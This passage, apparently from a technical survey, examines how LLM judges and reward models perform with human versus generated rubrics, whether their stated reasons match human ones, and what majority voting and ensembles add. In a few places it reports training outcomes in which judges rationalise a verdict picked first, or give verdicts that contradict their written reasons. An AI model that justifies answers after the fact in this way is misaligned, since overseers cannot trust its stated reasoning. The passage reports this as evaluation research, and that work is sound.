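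Zhang and colleagues drew the pairs from existing benchmarks, including HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench 2, and filtered them for difficulty. A pair could qualify if the prompt had several requirements, some of them unstated. For example, an explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents should avoid jargon even if the prompt doesn't mention it. A pair could also qualify if the worse response looked better, for instance because it was at least 1.5 times as long or sounded more confident. The researchers also had judge models write out evaluations, and looked for pairs on which this reasoning contained at least two distinct mistakes, such as an invented step.

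Nine annotators wrote the rubrics without seeing the responses. Two annotators worked on each prompt independently, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Every item is a yes-or-no question, and most rubrics have four to six items. If a prompt asks for a walking tour for elderly people, annotators would include rest breaks and accessible routes even if the prompt mentions neither.

### One judge, three conditions

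Each judge compared the same pairs without a rubric, with a rubric it had written from the prompt alone, and with the human rubric.

| Judge | No rubric (%) | Own rubric (%) | Human rubric (%) | Human minus own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
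| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

Replacing a judge's own rubric with a human one adds 22 to 28 points. Writing their own rubric helps most judges far less. Six of the seven gain only 1.6 to 6.5 points, while DeepSeek-v3.2 gains 19. With 1,147 pairs, a difference of less than about 4 points is weak evidence.

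Three scalar reward models (ArmoRM, InternLM2-Reward and Tulu-3) scored between 47.1% and 50.3%, and RM-R1-32B scored 44.6%. Most of the prompted judges scored higher than these models when using rubrics they generated themselves. But the three scalar models date from 2024, and Zhang and colleagues did not test Skywork-Reward-V2, which is misled much less by length and formatting.

The results for DeepSeek-v3.2 show how much the effect depends on the kind of prompt:

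| Domain | Share of pairs (%) | No rubric (%) | Own rubric (%) | Human rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 8.8 | 32.3 | 62.9 | 71.0 |
| Science and maths | 23.8 | 56.0 | 55.6 | 89.2 |
| Code | 23.9 | 46.9 | 58.7 | 92.6 |
| Safety | 7.0 | 33.8 | 31.3 | 95.0 |
| Chat | 36.5 | 26.5 | 61.3 | 79.7 |

DeepSeek's own rubrics help a lot on chat and instruction-following but not on science or safety. On instruction-following, the human-written rubric adds only another 8 points, probably because a model can copy stated requirements from the prompt about as well as a person can.

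The human rubric adds 34 points on science and maths, which is surprising because the judge still has to find the mistake. An expert writing a rubric for a physics question may include the right method or even the result. The annotation guidelines tell rubric writers to leave out features of the two responses, but not the correct answer. Some of the gain may come from extra knowledge in the rubric rather than from better criteria.

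### Comparing generated rubrics with human ones

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the generated rubrics overlap with the human ones. Suppose the human rubric for the blockchain prompt has four items: no jargon, an everyday comparison, a short answer and a patient tone. A model writes five: no technical terms, a familiar comparison, a mention of Bitcoin, a definition of mining, and headings. The first two match human items. (Both rubrics are invented.)

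Recall is the share of human items that the model recovered, here 2 out of 4, or 50%. The unmatched rate is the share of generated items with no human counterpart, here 3 out of 5, or 60%, so precision is 40%. The F1 score combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 0.44

The table gives results for five ways of prompting a model to write rubrics. OpenRubrics here is an untrained version of the method behind Rubric-RM.

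| Method | Items per rubric | Recall (%) | Unmatched (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3 | 74.1 | 24.8 |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4 | 54.1 | 38.3 |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4 | 76.2 | 28.3 |
| OpenRubrics | 15.4 | 47.5 | 72.6 | 31.5 |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8 | 68.7 | 38.2 |

None of the methods recovers much more than half of the human items. CheckEval has the highest recall, and it starts from general criteria that people selected.

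Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched rate a "hallucination rate", which makes it sound worse than it is. Some of the rate comes from length alone. If a human rubric has five items and a model writes fifteen, ten will be unmatched even if the model recovers each human item once, a rate of 67%. An unmatched item can also be useful. For example, a mention of Bitcoin might well help the grandparents.

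Another of their measurements supports this reading. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how necessary each rubric item was, using the lowest grade for irrelevant or invented demands. It gave that grade to 17.9% of the generated items and 10.1% of the human ones. Generated rubrics contain a larger share of useless items, but that share is far below 70%.

The matching is also uncertain. A Qwen model counted two items as a match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same responses. On a sample of 200 generated items, it agreed with human experts 79% of the time. If about 70% of the items in the sample had no match, a program that always answered "no match" would agree with the experts about 70% of the time.

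Higher recall also does not always mean better verdicts. CheckEval recovers more human items than OpenRubrics, but with DeepSeek-v3.2 as the judge, its rubrics give 53.8% accuracy, compared with 57.8% for OpenRubrics. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) lists other measures, such as whether a generated rubric and a human one give similar scores to the same responses. Two differently worded rubrics could still agree on that test.

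The low recall also appears outside RubricBench. *RubricRAG* (2026) compares generated and human rubrics on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and finds that models capture some of the general intent but miss the detailed clinical criteria. Either showing the model rubrics for similar questions or fine-tuning it on human rubrics brought its rubrics closer to the human ones, so models can learn some of what they miss.

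### When a rubric reverses the right verdict

One RubricBench prompt asks for generic Java code to convert queries from SQL to MongoDB, "to handle all the cases". The two work so differently that no converter could realistically cover every case. Response A is a partial converter that claims to handle everything. Response B explains that full coverage isn't feasible and offers code for a limited set of queries.

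The human rubric requires the response to admit the limit, define which queries it supports, and implement those, so B wins. The generated rubric requires a specific parsing library and programming pattern, neither of which the user asked for, and treats "all the cases" as a requirement. The judge therefore chose A, which hid its gaps, and marked B down as incomplete. The error came from the rubric, because the judge applied it faithfully.

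The same thing happened with a prompt that asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric favours the response that asks for the rate. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so the judge preferred a response that assumed 3%. The human verdict is more debatable here, because some users would rather get an estimate with a clearly stated assumption than a question.

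The gap between self-generated and human rubrics is largest on safety. Judges score between 25% and 39% with self-generated rubrics, depending on the method and the model, and between 89% and 95% with human rubrics. One prompt is a request for a fetishistic description of a celebrity's headless body. Under the human rubric, the criteria are whether the response refuses, recognises that the request is inappropriate, and keeps the refusal short and respectful. The generated rubric requires sensory detail and the full narrative, so a refusal fails it.

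A rubric that asks for a refusal almost determines the verdict, so a score above 90% with such a rubric is less impressive. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2 score only 33% to 34% on Safety without any rubric, so the rubrics they generated mostly failed to correct existing errors rather than causing new ones.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often lack the safety awareness to propose refusal criteria themselves. But they gave the models and the annotators different instructions. The OpenRubrics version of the model instructions calls for a checklist of whether a response "strictly and accurately follows all directives" and doesn't mention refusals, while the annotation guidelines list safety among the kinds of criteria to consider. Adding a sentence about harmful requests to the model instructions might close part of the gap.

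Safety scores for the same judge also vary widely between papers. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.9% for Rubric-RM-8B on RewardBench's Safety section, while Yue and colleagues got 57.7% in their rerun. The two groups may have used different prompts or versions of the model.

However, Safety contributes less to the overall gap than these cases suggest. It makes up only 7% of the pairs, and without it DeepSeek-v3.2 would still gain about 24 points from human rubrics.

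### Errors that remain with a human rubric

Even with human rubrics, six of the seven judges get 15% to 18% of the pairs wrong, and GPT-4o-mini gets 27% wrong. Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors largely to how judges apply the rubrics.

The clearest example is a coding prompt about the spacing of planets. The rubric requires a complete function that the user can paste in as a replacement. Response A provides one, but response B provides only a fragment. The judge noted that B failed this requirement but treated it as optional, choosing B for its better explanation.

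A second case is less clear. The prompt calls for a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. Response A is a screenplay with an invented quarterback, while B names a real one but sets the story in college football and isn't a screenplay. The judge counted the rubric items each response met and chose A, which met four out of five. Zhang and colleagues object that it weighted the criteria differently than people intended, but the rubric excerpt they print gives no weights.

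In a third case, two answers about hydration both met every rubric item. The judge had to pick a winner, so it added a criterion of its own. This looks more like a gap in the rubric than a mistake in applying it.

The SQL prompt also appears among these errors. Here the code in response A doesn't compile, while B compiles but leaves the conversion as comments. The judge chose B, and Zhang and colleagues count this as a mistake, although B was the right choice in their earlier example. The two examples may use different pairs, but if they use the same pair, at least one of them contradicts the label.

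How many errors come from applying the rubric probably depends on the task. When Yue and colleagues classified failed verdicts on RewardBench 2, faults in the rubric were especially common on Factuality, Focus and Safety. On Math and Precise IF, many failures occurred because the judge checked the answer wrongly, even though the rubric required the check.

### What the 27-point gap shows

The low scores without a rubric are weak evidence of how these judges perform on ordinary pairs. Zhang and colleagues selected many pairs because the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident, so a judge that favours such features will often score below 50%. DeepSeek-v3.2 scores 38.8%. Reversing all its verdicts would give 61.2%, more than it scores with its own rubrics. It can evidently tell the responses apart, but the filter selected pairs on which its preferences are often wrong.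 GPT-4o-mini also scores below chance, and the other five judges in the table score between 51% and 57%.

Filtering with judge models adds to this effect. If a pair qualifies because models reasoned badly about it, similar models will probably reason badly about it again, with or without their own rubric. A human rubric adds outside information, so it can help more on these pairs than on typical ones. If one pair in five in everyday use were as difficult as those in RubricBench, and the judge needed no help with the rest, a gap of 27 points would shrink to about 5.

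In a further test, Zhang and colleagues had two people and a Gemini model each judge 100 of the pairs with both kinds of rubric. This is their best evidence that the errors come from the rubric.

| Who judges | Gemini's rubric (%) | Human rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 54 | 83 |
| People | 61 | 92 |

Replacing Gemini's rubric with a human one adds 29 points when Gemini is the judge and 31 when people are, while replacing Gemini with a human judge adds only 7 or 9. Gemini with its own rubric falls 46 points short of a perfect score. A human rubric recovers 29 of those points, and a human judge recovers another 9. The last 8 are pairs that people get wrong even with a human rubric, because of an ambiguous label, a gap in the rubric or a mistake in applying it. With 100 pairs, each of these figures could be off by several points, but the effect of the rubric is far too large to be noise.

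This table has no result for people without a rubric, so we can't tell whether the generated rubrics misled people badly (if they would have scored 90% without one) or merely failed to help (if they would have scored 61%).

The gap therefore shows that on pairs like these, judges can use good criteria much better than they can write them. The judge, the pairs and the procedure stay the same, so neither the filter nor the doubts about matching can explain the gap. It doesn't show how often this happens on ordinary prompts, or that models can't write better rubrics. Zhang and colleagues found that sampling more rubrics or having the model revise them made almost no difference, but other instructions might make one. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a later attempt to close the gap, has even its baseline model outline a strong answer and list likely failures before writing four to seven rubric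 items.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

So far, a verdict has counted as correct if it matches the label, whatever reasons the judge gave. With only two possible verdicts, a judge can often be right by luck. If it judges a share g of the pairs for good reasons and guesses on the rest, its expected accuracy is:

accuracy = g + (1 − g) / 2

A judge with 75% accuracy might therefore have good reasons on only half of the pairs. A lucky answer is much less likely on a maths problem that could have thousands of answers. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), models rarely reached the right answer to a maths problem through invalid reasoning, but on HelpSteer3 pairs they often picked the right response and gave a flawed critique.

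Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how often judges give the same reasons as people. For 1,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, GPT-5 broke the human raters' written explanations into short, specific points, about four per pair. Each judge listed five reasons before its verdict, and a Qwen model matched these reasons to the human points. Each reason could match only one point, so a vague remark couldn't earn credit several times. The score, called rationale consistency, is the average share of human points that the judge's reasons match, with partial credit for partial matches.

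In one pair, the user asks for ads for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, chose response B, as the raters did. The raters gave four reasons, including that response A leaves out the product name and exceeds the limit. The o3 model found three of the four, for a score of 75%, while o3-mini found none. Instead, o3-mini praised B's emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters", and never checked the length of A's ads.

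Across 19 models, those with higher accuracy generally had higher rationale consistency, but there were large exceptions. The two OpenAI models had similar accuracy, yet o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower. The best models reached a consistency of only about 0.4.

This doesn't mean 60% of their reasons were wrong. GPT-5 kept only points about problems in the responses, so judges could get no credit for correctly naming a strength. A different set of human raters would probably miss some of the listed points too. The models' ranking is more reliable than their absolute scores, since it stayed much the same on a separate set of 207 creative-writing pairs with other annotators (rank correlation 0.85).

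Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually describes a model that hides its real goals during training. They did not test for this, and careless reasoning is enough to explain what they found.

### Training judges on their reasons

Wang and colleagues trained one version of a judge with a reward for correct verdicts alone, as in RM-R1's reinforcement learning, and another with a combined reward:

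reward = verdict score × reason score

The verdict score is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reason score is higher when more of the judge's reasons match human points and when the matching reasons come early in its list. Suppose there are four human points and the judge's first and third reasons match. The first match counts 1/1, and the second counts 2/3 because two of the first three reasons match. The score is then (1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. If the first two reasons had matched instead, the score would be (1 + 1) / 4, or 0.5.

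Rationale consistency was 0.25 before this training. Rewarding only the verdict lowered it to 0.21, and the combined reward raised it to 0.37. On creative writing, which was not part of the training, consistency started at 0.24. The verdict-only reward lowered it to 0.17, and the combined reward raised it only slightly, to 0.25.

The kind of reasons also changed. Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 label each reason for common faults. Reasons that praise one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% under the verdict-only reward and fell to almost zero under the combined one. The combined reward itself partly explains the fall, because the human points describe only problems and praise would rarely match them. The rise is more informative because the verdict-only reward doesn't directly favour praise. The judge may have chosen a winner first and then written something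 in its favour.

Judges that gave better reasons also gave more accurate verdicts. The combined reward raised the accuracy of RationaleRM, the 30-billion-parameter judge discussed earlier, from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench. A 14-billion-parameter version gained 3.1 and 9.1 points, respectively.

Qiyuan Chen and colleagues apply the idea to rubrics. Their judge, STEP-GRM, reads both responses, writes criteria, gives a verdict of A, B or tie on each one, and then names a winner. If it were rewarded only for choosing the right winner, it could pick A on a first impression and then write "A" next to every criterion. To prevent this, they train a separate small model that is given the prompt, the two responses and a single criterion, but not the judge's other verdicts or its final choice. During reinforcement learning, the judge is rewarded for the share of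 its criterion verdicts that match the checker's.

Suppose the judge writes four criteria, marks A better on all of them and correctly chooses A. The checker finds A better on two, B better on one and a tie on the fourth. The judge gets 1 for choosing the winner but 0.5 for its criterion verdicts.

Reference rubrics also guide the choice of criteria. During training, the judge's output is scored a second time with a reference rubric provided, and training reinforces the words that the rubric makes more likely. Neither the reference rubric nor the checker is available at test time.

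The table shows results on HelpSteer3. Criteria match measures how well the judge's criteria agree with the human feedback. Criterion accuracy is the share of verdicts on matching criteria that are correct.

| Version | Final verdict (%) | Criteria match (%) | Criterion accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation training only | 72.8 | 30.2 | 58.6 |
| Plus reward for the final verdict only | 74.9 | 27.4 | 54.3 |
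| STEP-GRM without the checker | 75.6 | 32.5 | 56.5 |
| STEP-GRM without the reference rubric | 76.2 | 28.8 | 63.4 |
| Full STEP-GRM | 76.7 | 35.3 | 65.8 |

The verdict-only reward again improves the verdicts but makes the reasons worse. The reference rubric mainly helps the judge choose relevant criteria, and the checker mainly helps it apply them. The full system's final accuracy is only 1.8 points higher than with verdict-only training here, and 1.4 points higher on the average of RewardBench and RM-Bench for the 4-billion-parameter version.

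Even when the full system's criterion matches a human one, it gets the verdict on that criterion wrong about a third of the time, so better rubrics alone would not remove its errors. Some of these apparent errors may come from the measurement, because a Qwen model turned the raters' comments into reference verdicts and did the scoring. The two studies also share a dataset and much of their measuring procedure, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence.

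Both studies score a judge's written reasons, which may not be the ones that decide its verdict. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the written reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted them. A more direct test would change one of the written criterion verdicts and check whether the final choice changes too.

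## What does majority voting add?

A language-model judge can give different verdicts on the same pair of responses, so some of its errors are due to chance. Voting@k can cancel out these errors by sampling k judgments of the same pair and taking the most common verdict.

### Five independent votes

Suppose a judge is right with probability p on every vote, and no vote depends on another. The majority of five is right if three, four or all five votes are right. There are ten ways to choose which three votes are right, five ways to choose four, and one way to choose all five:

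P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Rubric-RM-8B averages 70.1% with a single vote. If five votes were independent and each had a 0.701 chance of being right, the chances of exactly three, four and five correct votes would be 0.308, 0.361 and 0.169, so the majority would be right about 83.8% of the time. Tianci Liu and colleagues report an actual average of 73.0% with five votes. This gain of 2.9 points is about a fifth of the 13.7 points expected from independent votes.

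The formula assumes that the judge has the same chance of being right on every pair. In practice, the judge finds some pairs easy and gets others wrong nearly every time. All five votes come from the same model, with the same gaps in its knowledge, so if one vote is wrong, the others are likely to be wrong too.

In an invented example with 100 pairs, the judge is right 90% of the time on 72 pairs and only 20% of the time on the other 28.

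| Votes | Accuracy on the 72 easier pairs (%) | Accuracy on the 28 harder pairs (%) | Accuracy on all 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 20.0 | 70.4 |
| 3 | 97.2 | 10.4 | 72.9 |
| 5 | 99.1 | 5.8 | 73.0 |
| Very many | 100 | 0 | 72.0 |

Voting makes the judge's more frequent verdict on each pair more likely to win. This corrects occasional errors on the easier pairs, but it also removes occasional correct verdicts on the harder ones. With enough votes, accuracy approaches the share of pairs on which the judge is right more than half the time, here 72%. Going from five votes to very many lowers accuracy slightly, because the losses on the harder pairs outweigh the gains on the easier ones. The example comes close to Rubric-RM's two averages, although other mixtures of pairs would fit them as well.

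Voting makes verdicts more repeatable, but a repeatable verdict can still be wrong. On one of the easier pairs, two single runs agree 82% of the time, while two five-vote majorities agree 98% of the time. On a harder pair, agreement rises from 68% to 89%, but mostly on the wrong answer.

The gain from voting also can't exceed the share of single verdicts that differ from the majority verdict. That share averaged 13.6% on Yagubyan's closely matched pairs and is probably lower on ordinary pairs.

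### Where Rubric-RM gains

| Test set | 8B, five votes (%) | Gain over one vote | 4B, five votes (%) | Gain over one vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, Precise IF | 40.0 | +5.6 | 38.1 | +2.5 |
| FollowBench | 81.5 | +5.4 | 80.7 | +2.7 |
| RewardBench 2, Focus | 86.5 | +4.3 | 82.6 | +3.0 |
| PPE-IFEval | 70.8 | +3.8 | 66.2 | +1.4 |
| InfoBench | 83.8 | +3.0 | 83.0 | +3.7 |
| RewardBench, Chat | 89.9 | +1.7 | 88.7 | +1.5 |
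| IFBench | 67.1 | +1.7 | 64.9 | +1.7 |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 75.4 | +1.3 | 70.2 | +1.3 |
| RM-Bench, Chat | 67.0 | +1.3 | 63.8 | +1.2 |
| HelpSteer3 | 67.5 | +0.5 | 65.0 | +0.3 |
| Average | 73.0 | +2.9 | 70.3 | +1.9 |

The largest gain, 5.6 points on Precise IF, is just nine of the subset's 160 prompts. If each prompt required three comparisons with independent errors, accuracy per comparison rose only from about 70% to 74%.

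Most of the larger gains are on sets where the label depends on stated constraints. The judge may miscount sentences or overlook a forbidden word in one run but get it right in the next. Scores on HelpSteer3 hardly change for either model. There the judge may weigh clarity or detail differently from the human annotators, and that difference would recur in all five runs.

On HealthBench, the set of medical conversations, a version of Rubric-RM trained on scientific and medical rubrics rises from 68.3% to 72.9%.

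Liu and colleagues also compare Rubric-RM-8B with five votes (73.0%) to the much larger RM-R1-14B with one (71.7%), and write that Rubric-RM-8B wins. With one vote each, RM-R1-14B leads by 1.6 points, and if voting helped it as much as it helped Rubric-RM, it would reach 74.6%. They credit the improvement from voting to the stability of "rubric-based ensembles", but they didn't try voting with any other judge, so they can't tell whether the rubric contributes to it.

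### Voting without a rubric for each prompt

RRM-7B, one of the reasoning judges in Liu and colleagues' comparison, also improves with voting. Guo, Chi and colleagues (2025) trained it and a 32-billion-parameter version in *Reward Reasoning Model*, using the same verdict-only reward as RM-R1. Both models receive instructions that name only general qualities, such as accuracy, harmlessness and level of detail, rather than a rubric written for the prompt.

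| Test | Votes | RRM-7B (%) | RRM-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 16 | 82.2 → 84.8 | 91.2 → 91.9 |
| PandaLM, human preferences | 16 | 72.9 → 75.9 | 78.8 → 80.2 |
| PPE pairs, general knowledge | 5 | 66.5 → 68.3 | 80.5 → 81.3 |
| PPE pairs, maths | 5 | 88.0 → 90.5 | 94.3 → 95.4 |
| PPE pairs, science | 5 | 57.9 → 58.3 | 67.4 → 68.4 |
| PPE best of 32, general knowledge | 5 | 69.1 → 69.4 | 81.3 → 83.0 |
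| PPE best of 32, maths | 5 | 82.0 → 86.1 | 89.8 → 91.8 |
| PPE best of 32, science | 5 | 49.2 → 49.0 | 61.1 → 64.3 |

Majority voting over sixteen samples raises RRM-7B's accuracy on RewardBench from 82.2% to 84.8%. If the votes were independent, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. Accuracy rises by 4.4 points on Chat and 3.8 on Reasoning, but only 1.1 on Chat Hard and 0.6 on Safety. Voting probably helps less on Chat Hard because a model that prefers a polished but wrong answer in one sample is likely to prefer it in the others.

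The smaller model gains almost nothing on the science questions, where its pairwise accuracy is not far above chance. Voting over five samples won't help if the model lacks the physics knowledge needed to judge the answers. PandaLM doesn't follow the pattern from HelpSteer3. Its labels also come from people, but RRM-7B still gains 3 points, so voting can help with human preferences on some datasets.

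In the best-of-32 tests, the judge runs a knockout among 32 answers to the same question. That takes 31 comparisons, or 155 judgments with five votes each. Voting raises RRM-7B's maths score by 4.1 points in these tests, compared with 2.5 on single pairs. The gain may be larger because a good answer has to win five rounds, and voting lowers the risk of error in each.

For comparison, Guo and colleagues also trained a judge on the same data to give verdicts without written reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 80.2% on RewardBench. With written reasoning, a single verdict scored 2 points higher, and a majority vote over sixteen verdicts added another 2.6 points.

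### What changes from one vote to the next

The systems differ in what they resample. Rubric-RM resamples only the judgments, so all five votes use the same rubric. Voting can correct a run in which the judge misapplies a criterion, but not a rubric that omits the criterion. If the rubric for the request to build a homemade tattoo gun demanded instructions, it would count against the correct refusal in every vote.

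| System | Drawn afresh for each vote | Kept the same | How the votes combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM | Reasons and verdict | Rubric | Majority |
| RRM | Reasoning and verdict | General qualities in the instructions | Majority |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Principles, critique and scores | No written criteria | Sum of the scores |
| PaTaRM | Added criteria and scores | Basic criteria for the type of task | Average score or majority |

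The order of the responses can also vary between votes. This lets much of any position bias cancel out, whereas five votes in the same order would all repeat it.

### DeepSeek-GRM: adding up scores

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Zijun Liu et al., 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model designed to be sampled repeatedly. On each run, the model reads the prompt and the responses, writes principles for judging them and a critique, and gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The order of the responses changes with each run. A response's final score is the sum of its scores over all k runs.

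Summing scores can pick a different winner from majority voting. Suppose response A scores 8, 7 and 4 in three runs, while response B scores 7, 6 and 9. A wins two of the three runs, but B wins on the total, 22 to 19, because its margin in the third run is much larger than A's in the other two. This is useful if the larger margin reflects a serious error that the other runs missed, but harmful if there was no such error. Sums also separate responses more finely, since the total after 32 runs can be any whole number from 32 to 320.

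To limit the influence of bad runs, Zijun Liu and colleagues trained a second model, a scalar reward model they call a meta RM. It reads the principles and critique from a run and predicts whether the run's scores pick the right response. The system then keeps the half of the runs that the meta RM rates highest and adds up only their scores.

The next table gives averages over RewardBench, the two parts of PPE, and RMB. All the judges use Gemma-2-27B as their backbone. In greedy decoding, the model always takes the most likely next word, so it needs only one run.

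| Judge | Greedy, one run (%) | Random, one run (%) | Random, 8 runs (%) | Random, 32 runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LLM judge | 67.8 | 67.0 | 67.6 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-GRM, imitation training only | 68.8 | 67.8 | 69.3 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 69.9 | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM with the meta RM | not applicable | not applicable | 72.0 | 72.8 |

Zijun Liu and colleagues measure the gain from voting relative to a single random run. With 32 runs, DeepSeek-GRM gains 3.1 points, or 4.9 with the meta RM. But a single greedy run already gains 2 points over a random one, so 32 runs without the meta RM add only 1.1 points over greedy decoding. The plain judge does no better with eight runs than with one greedy run.

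Rubric-RM's judge also samples its output, and Tianci Liu and colleagues report no result for greedy judging. A single run at temperature zero might therefore achieve some of the 2.9-point gain they credit to voting.

Zijun Liu and colleagues think many runs help because each set of principles gives a different perspective on the responses. An ablation gives this only weak support. Without principles, the model scores 67.5% with greedy decoding and 68.0% with voting over eight runs, a gain of 0.5 points. With principles, the gain is 0.7 points. Principles raise accuracy by more than 2 points both with greedy decoding and with voting, but they hardly change the gain from voting.

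The meta RM adds more than going from 8 runs to 32. With 32 runs, keeping only the one it rates highest gives 71.5%, which is better than summing all 32. It can do this because telling a good critique from a bad one requires some information about which response is better, so the meta RM works partly as a second judge. The results by benchmark fit this explanation. The filter helps most on PPE Correctness (2.8 points), where an ordinary scalar model trained on compatible data beats DeepSeek-GRM, and least on RMB (1.3 points), where that scalar model does badly.

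### PaTaRM: average or majority?

*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) allows a comparison of two ways of combining runs of the same judge. The paper trains a judge to score responses one at a time. The judge starts from basic criteria for the type of task, such as correctness and logic for code, and adds one to three of its own before giving a score. On a question about cleaning a showerhead, it added simplicity and safety, and gave 8.3 to the answer with a detailed vinegar method and 4.8 to the one that recommended a brush.

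On RewardBench, Jian and colleagues found clear gains from averaging PaTaRM's scores over eight runs, and steadier but smaller gains from majority voting. They suggest that PaTaRM's training explains the advantage of averaging. During training, PaTaRM scores both responses in a pair several times, and each score for the better response earns a reward only if it exceeds the average score of the worse one. PaTaRM therefore learns to separate the two responses' average scores, and averaging at test time relies on that separation. A judge trained only to name winners might not gain more from averaging than from voting.

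More generally, a majority vote counts a win by 0.1 the same as a win by 3 and discards ties, while an average uses the size of every difference.

### More rubrics from the same writer

Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from sampling several rubrics on RubricBench, although this could help if a fixed rubric limits what voting can do. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with 4 sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed between 56.7% and 57.5%. With 1,147 pairs, the decline for GPT-4o-mini is too small to mean much, but a large improvement would have been detectable.

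This is probably because the rubrics share the same faults. If a model treats "all the cases" as a requirement for the SQL converter that no one could realistically write, it will probably do so in most of its rubrics. Neither merging 32 such rubrics into one long list nor voting across them adds the missing item.

Zhang and colleagues contrast this with human rubrics, where adding criteria raises scores. Gemini 3 Flash scores 75.4% with two randomly chosen items from the human list and 85.3% with up to eight, while GPT-4o-mini rises from 64.5% to 72.7%. But each added item restores part of a list that annotators had already checked, while each added model rubric is another attempt by the same model. The result therefore shows that omitting criteria lowers scores, but not that human rubrics respond better to resampling.

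Sampling does sometimes produce good criteria. In a preliminary test, Zijun Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write principles and scores four times for each item, and kept the principles whose scores agreed with the label. With these principles, Gemma-2-27B's accuracy on Chat Hard was 68.0%, compared with 64.0% with its own principles and 59.1% with none. But selecting them required the correct answers, which a judge doesn't have in use.

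Asking for different kinds of criteria may work better than repeating the same request. Fu and colleagues found that five rubric writers with different roles did better than five runs of a single rubric writer.

### Ensembles of scorers

A scalar reward model gains nothing from repeated runs, because it gives the same score each time. Having the model write a critique before scoring doesn't necessarily help. Zijun Liu and colleagues tested CLoud, a model of this type, on the same Gemma backbone. Its critiques varied a lot between runs but its scores barely changed, and eight runs improved its benchmark average by only 0.3 points.

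Scorers can be combined in an ensemble, the equivalent of voting, in which several separately trained scorers judge the same responses. They may differ in backbone, training data or only random initialization. Suppose response A's score minus response B's is 0.7, −0.2 and 0.4 for three scorers. The average difference is 0.3, so A wins. A would also win a majority vote by two to one.

Averaging needs care because each scorer has its own scale. If the second scorer's differences were typically ten times as large, its −0.2 would become −2 and outweigh the other two. Dividing each scorer's differences by their usual size avoids this, and so does a simple majority vote.

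Ensembles can share errors, just as repeated votes can. Three scorers trained on the same preference pairs may all have learned to favour longer responses. Scorers with different data and backbones should share fewer errors, but they require training several models, while repeated voting only requires running the same language-model judge again.

Tianci Liu and colleagues labeled part of Rubric-RM's training data with a small ensemble of two scorers, Athene-RM-8B and the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2. They did not test this ensemble on their benchmarks, where it would have been a natural comparison for five votes from Rubric-RM.

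### Comparing judges at equal compute

Extra votes require extra computation, which a developer could instead use for a larger judge, longer reasoning or several scorers. A fair test would give every method the same budget, measured in total computation or in running time on the same hardware. Each method could use that budget in whatever way works best for it, under the same rules for ties and response order. The budget should include writing rubrics and running any filter. The test should also be repeated at several budgets, because a method that wins at a small budget may stop improving as the budget grows.

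None of these papers tests majority voting against a single run of a larger model given equal time. In Tianci Liu and colleagues' timings, one run of RM-R1-14B takes as long as two or three runs of Rubric-RM-8B, so five votes from Rubric-RM-8B would probably take longer than one run of RM-R1-14B, although reusing the rubric saves some time.

Zijun Liu and colleagues come closer by comparing extra votes with a larger model. On RewardBench, 32 runs of the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM roughly match one greedy run of the 671-billion-parameter version. For outputs of the same length, the 32 runs would need more computation even if the larger model used all its parameters for every word, since 32 times 27 billion is 864 billion. The larger model is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters for each word, so the real difference is bigger. The smaller model still needs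 much less memory, which may matter more to a developer with limited hardware.

Guo and colleagues' results allow another rough comparison. They had RRM pick the best of eight answers to maths questions, either in a knockout or by comparing every pair of answers and computing chess-style Elo ratings. The knockout with eight votes per match took 56 judgments and scored 88.7% with RRM-7B and 90.4% with RRM-32B. Comparing every pair once took half as many judgments and scored almost the same, at 88.5% and 90.3%. At least when there are several answers to rank, comparing each one with more opponents may be a better use of computation than judging the same pair again.

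## Do higher benchmark scores lead to better trained models, and at what cost?

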